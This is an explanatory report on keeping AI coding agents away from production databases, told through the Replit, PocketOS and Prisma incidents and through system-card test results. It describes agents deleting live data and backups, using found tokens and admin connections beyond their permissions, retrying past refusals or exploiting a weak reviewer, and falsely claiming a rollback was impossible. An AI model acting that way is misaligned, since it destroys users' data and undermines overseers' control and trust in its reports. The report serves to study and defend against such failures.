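# Isolated development databases and feedback loops for AI coding agents

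## Coding agents, databases and the environments they work in

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it acts again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Most software of any size keeps its records in a database, so an agent that works on the software will sooner or later change a database too, sometimes in ways that nobody can undo. Common advice is to give the agent its own development database, let it test its work there, and keep it from writing to the databases that customers and colleagues depend on. Judging that advice requires knowing roughly how an agent runs commands and how a program finds its database.

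### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on anything, it needs a second program, which the programmer Simon Willison calls a harness in *How coding agents work*. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a function the harness can run to do something such as read a file, search the web or run a command in the shell, a text interface for operating a computer.

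In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles the model's output, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can use the result in its next output. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

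By the time that final message appears, the commands have run and their effects are on a disk or in a database. The text in its prompt is also the model's only view of the system. If a command deletes every row of a table, PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, prints DELETE and the number of rows deleted, which doesn't show whether the table was a practice copy or the real one.

The shell is the most powerful of the usual tools because an agent can use it to do anything its user could do by typing commands. Claude Code and similar agents therefore ask for approval before almost every command, unless the user turns this off. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) finds these constant requests tedious and thinks they also weaken the agent's main strength, trying things until one works. He prefers to let the agent run unattended on a machine where it can do little harm. He adds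 that most people skip this protection and take the risk.

### What a database holds and how it changes

A hypothetical company runs a booking service with 200,000 customers. Its database is an organised store of records, kept in tables, and a database program lets many people and applications use them at once. The customers table has one row for each customer and one column for each kind of fact, such as name or email address. The schema is the structure of the database: its tables, their columns and the rules that the data must obey, for instance that every booking belongs to an existing customer.

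SQL is the language people and programs use to give a database commands. A single SQL command can look up one customer or delete the entire customers table, and the database runs either one without confirmation. A transaction groups several commands so that either all of them take effect or none does. The application can cancel all the commands until it commits the transaction. After that, the old values are gone unless someone kept a backup.

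A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to act on a system. An agent that holds the booking application's database password can do anything in the database that the application can, regardless of what the agent's user intended.

A migration is a script that changes a database's schema, and sometimes its data, from one version to the next. *Database change management*, guidance from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes the usual arrangement. Each script has a sequence number and is kept in version control, the shared history of a project's code. Each database has a table listing the migrations already run on it, and a tool runs any that are missing. The same script can therefore run first on a practice database and later on the real one. This lets an agent do useful database work away from real data, because it produces a file that a colleague can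 read and then run elsewhere.

### Four environments

A team usually runs several copies of its application at the same time, each connected to a database. Programmers call each copy, together with its database, an environment.

| Environment | Who uses it | What data it holds | What its loss would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | One programmer or one agent, while writing code | Invented rows, or a cleaned copy of real ones | The time it takes to rebuild |
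| Testing | The whole team, to check changes before release | Test records on which several people rely | Colleagues' work in progress, and the validity of their results |
| Staging | The team, for a last rehearsal of a release | Data close to production in form and size | A delayed release |
| Production | Customers, through the live application | The live records of real users | Lost bookings, an outage, perhaps legal trouble |

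People use these names loosely. Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, starts with only development, test and production environments, according to *Configurations* in the Ruby on Rails Documentation. In Rails, "test" means the place where automated tests run, often on a scratch database that nobody else sees. In this report, "testing database" means a shared database on which a team checks changes before release, and staging is its most production-like form. Some organisations keep several of these. *Part 3*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions separate deployments for staging, user acceptance and performance testing.

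Damage to a shared database is easy to underrate when no customer notices it. *Enabling Evolutionary Database Development*, by Sadalage and Hartman, follows a fictional developer, Jen, whose team shares one development database. One colleague is debugging a data migration, and another has left test records that Jen does not understand. She may break their work if she changes the schema, and she can't trust her test results if they change it while she is testing. The team gets by with messages asking that nobody reset the data for an hour. This arrangement is already a nuisance for people, and it works badly for an agent that runs hundreds of commands between messages to its user.

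### How an application finds its database

The code of a well-built application does not contain the address of its database. The address belongs to the configuration, which The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a set of rules for building web applications, defines as everything likely to vary between development, staging and production while the code stays the same. Database addresses and credentials are the standard examples. They sit in a small file or in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. On a programmer's laptop, the booking service's file might contain these lines:

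```
DATABASE_HOST = dev-db
DATABASE_NAME = bookings
DATABASE_USER = booking_app
DATABASE_PASSWORD = ********
```

Many applications put all four values in a single variable, DATABASE_URL, so one wrong line is enough to send every command to a different database. On Replit, a service where people build applications with an agent, that variable has one value in the workspace and another in the published application.

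This arrangement lets a team exchange a local database for a hosted one without changing the code, as The Twelve-Factor App recommends. But the code then looks the same whichever database it connects to, and the environment's name is no safeguard. According to *Rails database connection behavior*, from the hosting company Heroku, a Rails application that finds a value in DATABASE_URL connects to that address regardless of its environment, so an application in development mode can have a live connection to production.

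GitHub, the code-hosting company, destroyed its own production database through an error of this kind in 2010, before coding agents existed. According to GitHub's *Today’s Outage*, an engineer was upgrading the company's automated testing system when a configuration error pointed it at production. As designed, the tests began by destroying and recreating the database so that they would start from a known state, and this wiped the production data. Staff restored the data from a backup, leaving out one very large table at first to save time, and warned that changes made since the backup might be lost. The first item in their plan afterwards was to make the production machines unreachable from the testing machine.

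Agents run the same sort of command, sometimes because a tool's output recommends it. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* acknowledges that older versions of Prisma, a popular database tool, suggested a full reset whenever the database got into a state that the tool could not manage, although the command was intended for development. People followed the suggestion and deleted their databases, and later their agents did too. An agent's loop puts such a suggestion straight into the prompt from which the model produces its next command.

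### The advice in three parts

Stated in full, the advice runs as follows:

1. The agent gets its own development database, which it may change, break and rebuild without asking anyone.
2. The agent gets checks that it can run against that database, so that the result of each attempt can guide the next.
3. The agent gets no means of writing to the production database or to the shared testing database. Its changes arrive there only as files, after review, through a process that the agent does not control.

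The idea of giving each developer a separate database predates coding agents. In *Evolutionary Database Design* (2003), Martin Fowler and Pramod Sadalage wanted every developer to have a sandbox where experiments would affect nobody else. Sadalage and Hartman concede that most teams never got that far, because realistic copies took money, time and the attention of database administrators. On the blog of Databricks, which sells database branches, they argue that cheap branches have now removed this obstacle. A branch is a separately writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original.

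Another vendor, Xata, turns the advice into a routine for agents in *Postgres for AI coding agents*. Users create a branch for each task and give the agent only that branch's connection details. The agent runs its migrations, tests and data changes only on that branch. A person reviews the code and schema differences before merging, then deletes the branch.

Opinions differ on how isolated an agent's environment should be. Willison recommends credentials for "test or staging environments where any damage can be well contained". For someone who works alone, this is nearly as strict as giving the agent its own environment, since nobody else depends on the staging database. In a team it is less strict, because an agent with a staging credential can spoil a colleague's test. Willison himself went further than his recommendation when he wanted Claude Code to experiment with deployments on the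 hosting service Fly.io. He created a separate organisation there for that one investigation, set a budget of $5, and issued a key that could change nothing outside that organisation.

### Sandboxes and read-only access

A sandbox cannot replace a separate database. It restricts the files and secrets that an agent's processes can read and the network connections they can open, which keeps a bad command from wiping a laptop. But a database usually runs outside the sandbox, often on another machine. If the sandbox permits the connection and the agent has the password, a command to delete a table works just as it would without the sandbox.

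Isolation can also be partial. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through MCP, a standard for connecting outside services to a model, must enforce their own limits, and users might add a database connection this way. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. An agent tries several approaches in separate copies of a running program, but the copies share one database, so trial changes from one attempt leak into the others.

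A read-only credential lets an agent read production data but not change it. This satisfies the ban on writing and can help the agent learn what the real data look like, but the agent cannot use it to test a migration, because a migration is a write. Read-only access also does not prevent private data from leaking. Ang and colleagues distinguish the safety of a system's state, which isolated copies protect, from the safety of its data, which depends on controlling where information flows. An agent with read-only access can still copy 200,000 customer email addresses into a prompt, a log file or a message to an outside service.

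### The booking service's problem

The invented booking service has never required email addresses to be unique. Some customers have registered twice with the same address, and password resets now sometimes go to the wrong account. The company asks its coding agent to ensure that no two accounts can share an address.

The obvious fix is a one-line migration that adds a unique constraint, a schema rule that makes the database reject a second row with the same value. The migration works on an empty table but fails on the real one while duplicates remain, and Replit lists this among the database changes that need care. Somebody has to decide what to do with the duplicate accounts, and an agent in a loop may well respond to the error with the shortest repair. Deleting the newer account of each pair would make every address unique and let the migration run, but it could also delete the bookings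 that customers had made through those accounts.

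## The case against letting agents write to production

If an agent deletes the newer account of each duplicate pair on a development copy of the booking service's database, the company loses the few minutes it takes to reset the copy. If the agent runs the same command on production, customers lose their bookings. The case for keeping agents away from production starts from this difference and has four premises:

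1. Coding agents sometimes run destructive commands that nobody requested.
2. Written instructions make such commands rarer but do not reliably prevent them.
3. The largest possible loss depends on the agent's reach (everything its credentials, files and network connections allow it to change) and not on the task.
4. Some of these losses are permanent.

The conclusion is that a company should remove the agent's ability to write to production, because that is the factor it can control most directly. Each of the four premises can be disputed, and one incident from 2025 is relevant to all of them.

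### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to try vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to a model in ordinary language. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and then he found that it had deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) relies mainly on Lemkin's own posts.

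Two instructions should have prevented this. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which draws on Lemkin's screenshots, a file named replit.md contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to production. Fortune reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin later said that the records were real but the application was a demo. He still estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

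When Lemkin looked into recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. He kept using the service and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July. By his account, the agent broke it seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a tool.

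Most of this comes from one angry customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact. In a post quoted by Fortune, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. heise online reports that Replit was then using one database for preview, testing and production, so the agent's ordinary working database was the live one.

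Lemkin also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". He may have meant inventing data, because in The Register the remark follows a description of a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. People often take it to refer to the deletion.

The agent's "confession" calls for even more caution. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" on finding the database apparently empty. A model generates such an explanation like any other text, here from a prompt that already included an accusation, so it is neither a memory of what happened nor evidence of the cause. The account also doesn't fit together well. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, something else may have emptied it. Another message put the loss at "months of work", although Lemkin had announced day seven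 of his vibe coding on 17 July. The same agent was also wrong about the rollback. A timed log of the commands that reached the database would be much better evidence, but the press accounts cite none.

Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version of the separation, then in beta. Changes went to a development database by default, and developers had to move them to production themselves. All three measures limit what the agent can do or make its actions easier to undo, and none relies on the agent following instructions better.

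### Destructive commands that nobody requested

A single case can't establish that agents in general behave this way. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, are better evidence, because OpenAI can examine its own models' records and has little reason to invent failures. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026. A user inside OpenAI had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (software-simulated computers). It could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. Some unsaved work may have been lost.

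OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to models being too eager to complete the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Models also make simple mistakes. The Decoder reports "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redirect the $HOME variable to a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the user's entire home directory. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog, but the mechanism is believable, since GitHub's automated tests wiped its production database in much the same way in 2010.

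Harmless-sounding requests can have the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently erase files. OpenAI also observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. This matters for any database that people and agents share, because the agent will keep encountering rows it did not create.

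People also delete databases, as GitHub's accident showed. The case against letting agents write to production doesn't depend on agents being the only danger. GitHub planned the same remedy, cutting off access to production, which suggests, if anything, that the advice should cover people too. Agents do differ in pace, since one request can set off hundreds of commands with nobody watching. Nobody knows whether agents make more destructive errors per task than engineers, because there are no reliable rates for either.

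### How often it happens

The most ambitious attempt to count incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, the security press and practitioner forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

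The figure of 188 incidents is less reliable than it appears. Halamish and Tokarev sort the incidents into three categories of 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218. Some incidents may fall into two categories, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The collection also includes incidents that don't involve databases, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers and an agent that moved a user's cryptocurrency between two of his own accounts. The most relevant figure is 65 cases of deletion, though these cover files, code and cloud resources as well as databases.

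The two researchers found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater press interest could produce a similar rise. As they point out, many companies also keep such accidents quiet. Most important, the count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. It does show that these accidents happen repeatedly.

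An assumed rate can still show how a small risk adds up. Suppose that the booking service's agents complete 50 tasks on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 tasks a year, and that one task in 10,000 ends in a destructive error on a database that the agent can write to. The chance that a given task goes well is 0.9999. The chance that all 12,500 go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 12,500 times, which is about 0.29. That leaves a 71% chance of at least one destructive error in the year. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

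| Assumed rate of destructive errors | Expected errors in 12,500 tasks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 1.2% |

The calculation treats tasks as independent, but in practice they aren't. Ten agents with the same faulty configuration could all fail on the same morning. For a given average failure rate, this clustering means failures occur on fewer days, with more of them on each of those days.

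A company can't easily measure its own rate of destructive errors either. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without one. At 12,500 tasks a year, that would take almost two and a half years, and the company would probably change models several times in that time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to giving a measured rate. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, redo the last turn of each with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 turns, or about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, or about one in 740. Deleting data without approval counts towards these totals, but so do disabling a monitoring system and uploading private files to an unapproved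 service, so the figures don't give a rate of deletions. They also cover only the final turn of each task.

### Instructions and approval prompts

An instruction in a file such as replit.md can change which commands the model is likely to produce, but the database doesn't receive that instruction and will run any command the agent's credential permits.

Instructions can still reduce harmful actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI reworded them to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI, which reports these results in its card, had similar success with a confirmation policy, written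 rules for when a model must stop and get the user's approval. In simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%, although its rate of service disruptions stayed at about 1%.

So a clear written rule takes little effort and is worth having. But two runs in 500 is still a lot for a company that completes 50 tasks a day, if a similar rate held in real work. It might not, because Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

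Approval prompts are a stronger control than instructions because the harness doesn't run the command until somebody agrees. Vaughan supports the view that they are enough. He finds that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol happened in full-access mode, which has no sandbox and doesn't require approval. Nobody has published how many people use each mode, so this doesn't show how much safer the restricted modes are, but it does show that some users switch the protection off, as Willison observed.

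Even a user who leaves the prompts on may learn little from them. A script name like `npm run db:push` doesn't show which database the script will connect to or how many rows it will delete. Boredom also makes dangerous commands easier to miss. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who approves 200 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten weeks, after thousands of harmless ones.

OpenAI's Codex has a feature called Auto-review, which can use a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI tested what agents do after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal in OpenAI's tests. In AISI's simulations, however, it asked before acting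 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead without permission after receiving only automated messages.

Approvals work well when they are rare and the person giving them can see what will change. A reviewed release meets those conditions much better than a prompt that appears every few minutes, so approvals are a reason to route production changes through a release process rather than let the agent keep a production password.

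### How reach sets the size of the loss

In the cases so far, the damage had little to do with the request. Lemkin's agent deleted live records while developing a demo. GPT-5.6 changed a variable and erased a home directory. At PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, an agent on a routine task deleted the whole production database, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The booking service's agent is assigned only a narrow task involving email addresses, but if it has the application's password, it can delete all 200,000 customer records.

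An agent correcting a spelling mistake on a web page is less likely to run a migration than one changing the schema. But if a company gives both agents the same credentials, either could cause the same worst-case damage.

Agents can also use credentials that no one deliberately gave them. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace. When the model was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to write the memberships directly into the underlying database. In another, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and the model took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching out credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol was, even though it was flagged less often overall. An agent can therefore use a production password from any file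 it can read, even if the password's owner has forgotten the file exists.

Halamish and Tokarev summarise a press report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment while troubleshooting. This set off an outage of roughly 13 hours in the systems that Amazon's cloud customers use to analyse their costs. Amazon has denied that AI was to blame, so the outage is weak evidence that agents make destructive choices by themselves. It is better evidence for restricting agents' permissions, because a tool with no right to delete production resources could not have deleted them, whether or not AI was to blame.

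Ang and colleagues base their argument for safer environments on this kind of worst case. They argue that an agent's benefits accumulate slowly over many successful tasks, while the damage from a failure happens all at once and is hard to reverse. A better average doesn't help much if a catastrophe remains possible, so the environment has to limit the damage. The argument is partly psychological, since they also cite research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A company willing to treat a deleted database as an ordinary business expense could reject that part, but it would still need to know how large the expense could get, which depends on what the agent can access.

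### Backups and permanent losses

The Replit case counts against the claim that losses are permanent, because Lemkin got his data back. GitHub also restored most of its data from a backup in 2010. Someone might reasonably conclude that a company with good backups can let its agents write to production and accept occasional disruption.

That works only if the backups survive the accident. The OECD notes that at PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database. Backups don't protect against an agent whose credentials can delete them. People also have to know that they can restore the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim to have deleted a database, but a less stubborn customer might have believed the false message and given up.

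Even a safe backup lacks any changes made after it was taken. If the booking service copies its database at two in the morning and an agent deletes the customers table at five in the afternoon, the copy lacks fifteen hours of bookings. Some database services record changes continuously and can restore the data as it was at a chosen moment, which reduces the loss to minutes of data. The booking service is still down during the restoration, and restoring the database does not undo effects outside it, such as cancellation emails that customers have already read and rooms that hotels may have resold.

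Backups help least with damage that nobody notices. Halamish and Tokarev count 23 incidents of this kind, including one in which an agent passed off invented records as real data. Suppose the booking service's agent merges accounts that have the same email address, including those of couples who share one, and the company discovers this three weeks later. Restoring the backup from before the merge would erase three weeks of valid bookings. Otherwise, somebody has to separate the couples' accounts by hand, possibly with no record of who booked what.

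The premise therefore holds, but in fewer cases than the headlines suggest. If there are tested backups that the agent cannot touch, most outright deletions cause expensive interruptions. Permanent loss is more likely when the agent can reach the backups, the data has changed since the last backup, or the error goes unnoticed.

### Whether newer models are careful enough

If models become careful enough, the first premise might stop being true in practice. OpenAI has measured one kind of carefulness since early 2026. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. OpenAI then built an evaluation of "data-destructive actions" to check whether the training had worked. The score reflects how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions while it does its own work, and higher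 is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and the GPT-5.6 card, from July, give these scores:

| Model | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 0.73 |

The scores rose and then fell. OpenAI's partial explanation is that it tested and released earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. The smaller, cheaper models did worse than Sol, which matters to a company that uses them to save money. These tests plant user changes in the agent's way, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that the model destroys data in 17% of ordinary tasks. They also concern edits to a workspace, so a model could score well and still mishandle a migration.

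In a harder test, agents had to undo their own work after a long session without disturbing the user's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases, up from 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but users still lost some work in the other 43%.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the best evidence for the optimists. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without the confirmation policy, it took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for both models. This test differs from the one in the table, so its results can't be added to that series.

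OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its related tests of whether Astra respects restrictions does not establish that a model will behave in other settings. Astra may also behave differently when it is being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the 54,218 coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore seems real, at least on work that resembles OpenAI's own.

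In the earlier table, a further fall in the error rate cuts a company's chance of an accident from 71% to 12% or 1.2%. But the company would have to take the new rate largely on trust, for the reasons already given, and a later model could be worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on OpenAI's own measure.

### Weighing the cost of withholding access

The four premises show that write access to production carries a risk, but whether a company should withhold it also depends on what the company would lose. Without write access, the agent could still write code, run tests and prepare migrations, but the company would lose the convenience of having it apply its own changes.

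Suppose that 5% of the booking service's 12,500 tasks end in a database change, and that a person needs ten minutes to check and release each one. That takes about 104 hours a year. At one destructive error in 10,000 tasks, the company can expect 1.25 errors a year, so withholding access is worthwhile if an average error loses the company more than about 83 hours of work. Lemkin put his loss at 100 hours for a demo. At one error in 100,000 tasks, the threshold rises to about 830 hours. A company with 200,000 customers could still lose that much to recovery, refunds and support calls. At one in a million, the threshold is more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work, and the case for withholding access would then depend on the few accidents that could ruin the business.

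These inputs are invented, and a company with better ones should use them. The calculation shows that the argument can hold even when the error rate is quite uncertain, as long as checking a change costs little and losing the database would be expensive. The argument is weakest for a prototype with no users and no data worth keeping, though its database would hardly count as a production database.

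Denying agents write access to production is hardest to justify in an emergency. When a booking service is down, an agent with write access might repair the fault sooner by skipping ten minutes of checking. But engineers usually spend most of an emergency finding the cause, and an agent can help with that using read-only access. It can then write the repair for the engineer on duty to read and run.

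Withholding write access deliberately leaves an agent one way to change production, through a reviewed file. If a migration deletes the newer account in every duplicate pair and the reviewer misses that line, customers lose their bookings, just as they would if the agent had run the command itself.

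## What makes a development database isolated

The booking service's agent needs a database to test its migration on before handing it over. Calling that database "development" doesn't make it safe. On Replit in July 2025, the agent did its everyday work in the live database.

A development database is isolated if nothing the agent does can change production or another worker's data. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. But work on one database can affect another by only a few routes, and a team can check each of them. This gives five conditions:

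| Condition | What can happen otherwise | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Address: no database address in the agent's files or settings leads to production | A practice command runs on live data | Look up where each address leads, whatever its name |
| Credentials: no password, key or token within the agent's reach works on production | The agent connects to production by a route nobody planned | Try each one on production from the agent's machine and expect a refusal |
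| Storage: nothing the agent can delete holds production data or its backups | Clearing the copy destroys the original | Find out which disk holds each database and each backup |
| Outside effects: no emails, payments or messages leave the environment | A test charges or alarms real customers | Run the application on the copy and watch its outgoing connections |
| Load: heavy work on the copy does not slow the original | A large test query makes the live site time out | Find out whether the two share a processor, memory or disk |

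"Production" in this table also includes the shared testing database, since colleagues can lose work there in the same ways. A branch meets the storage condition as long as no write or deletion in the branch can alter the data it shares with the original.

The address and credential conditions overlap so that a team that gets one wrong is still protected by the other. But a single DATABASE_URL contains both the address and the password, so pasting the wrong line breaks both conditions at once. A network rule that blocks connections from the agent's machine to production is therefore worth adding, because a mistake in a configuration file cannot change it. GitHub planned this kind of barrier after its accident in 2010.

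### Arrangements that resemble isolation

Some teams let an agent try changes on production inside a transaction, then cancel the transaction at the end. This should restore the old data, but the agent still has a password to the production database, and one commit makes its changes permanent. In MySQL, a command that changes a table's structure automatically commits that change and any earlier ones in the transaction.

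Even a transaction that ends as planned can block other users while it is open. When PostgreSQL adds a unique constraint to the customers table, it locks the table so that nobody else can read or change it until the transaction ends. A person running a prepared script might hold the lock for a few seconds. An agent can hold it longer because it sends each result back to the model and waits for the next command, and customers can't log in during that time.

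A separate schema on the same server offers a little more protection. In PostgreSQL, "schema" can also mean a named group of tables inside one database. The booking service could give its agent a schema called `agent_dev` and leave the live tables in one called `public`. The two schemas would share an address, a disk and often a password.

If a command refers to a table only as `customers`, PostgreSQL searches its schemas (named groups of tables) in a set order and uses the first table with that name. The search order might put `agent_dev` first and `public`, which holds the live table, second. An agent that deletes its own `customers` table and then repeats the command will then delete the live one, if its account has permission.

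A read replica is a copy that receives every change from production and accepts no others. It takes heavy queries off the production server, so it suits an agent diagnosing a fault. But the agent can't test a migration there, because the replica is read-only. PostgreSQL's usual replication method also copies accounts and their passwords, so an agent with a password for the replica can normally log in to production by changing the host name. It can then write to production if the account has write permission.

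An agent can still reach production from inside a container, which is a packaged program that runs with its own files and a restricted view of the machine. If a developer starts the container with the production DATABASE_URL among its settings, the agent can connect to production as easily as it could from outside.

Shared folders can also undo the separation of a container or virtual machine. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog whose account calls for some caution, describes a command that deleted everything on a Linux system running inside Windows. The Linux system could access the Windows drives as folders, so the command also deleted files on the C: and D: drives.

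### A live address used as scratch space

Prisma, the database tool whose older versions suggested full resets, has a feature that makes a wrong address unusually dangerous. To prepare a migration, versions before Prisma 8 have to work out what the database would look like if every earlier migration had run as written. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains how the tool does this:

1. Prisma creates an empty scratch database, called the shadow database.
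2. It runs the project's whole migration history there.
3. It compares the result with the development database and with the schema that the developer wants.
4. It deletes the shadow database.

Some hosting services don't allow Prisma to create databases, so developers who use them must create the shadow database by hand and give Prisma its address. At the start of each run, Prisma empties whatever database is at that address. Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma does this without asking for confirmation. Prisma's documentation warns developers not to enter the address of their main database, because this might delete all the data in it.

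In July 2026 an agent reportedly wiped a live database by using it as a shadow database. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a news report in Russian. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, a new model from Anthropic, to the database, which was hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the schema by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a schema, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them.

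The damage was modest. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика* reports that the developer later said the project had almost no users and that only 21 of its pages had no backup. The developer restored 96 pages and rebuilt the rest.

All of this comes from one user's Reddit post, so the *Prisma* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, presents the case as something a developer reported. The mechanism is better established than the incident, because Prisma documents it and another user described the same mistake two months earlier. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) asked the hosting company Railway for help after someone ran `migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database and about nine months of records disappeared. No one in the thread mentions an agent, so people can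 evidently make this mistake without one.

An approval prompt might not have prevented this, because the danger came only from combining `diff` with that address. The name `diff` suggests a harmless comparison, and the address was a correct one for the project.

Agents can also get bad advice from the instruction files they load. Playbooks' *supabase-prisma-database-management*, a public instruction file for agents, includes a note that Supabase's free tier allows the same database to serve as the shadow database, which contradicts Prisma's warning. Nothing links this file to the July incident.

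Prisma 6.15 added a request for explicit confirmation when the tool detects that an agent is running a forced reset (Prisma, 2025). On 17 July 2026, Prisma extended the check to `db push`, which can also destroy data (Prisma, 2026). Eleven days later, the agent in the Supabase case used a different command. Checks on particular commands do not protect a database from commands they don't cover.

Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the schema, without connecting to any database. It also stores a version marker in each database and won't run a migration on a database that isn't at the right starting version. Madden writes that this stops a migration when somebody has supplied the wrong address, but it does so only if the database at that address is at a different version from the intended one. Just before a release, the booking service's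 development and production databases might both be at version 41, and a migration from 41 to 42 would then run on either.

Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the password from opening its own connection. In the July case, it would have been safer to give the agent only the address and password of a disposable database, because the same command would then have emptied a database that nobody needed.

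### A forgotten token and a shared volume

At PocketOS, the company that makes software for rental businesses, the agent was not supposed to be working on production at all. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it had a routine task in the staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

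1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, which hosted the company's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
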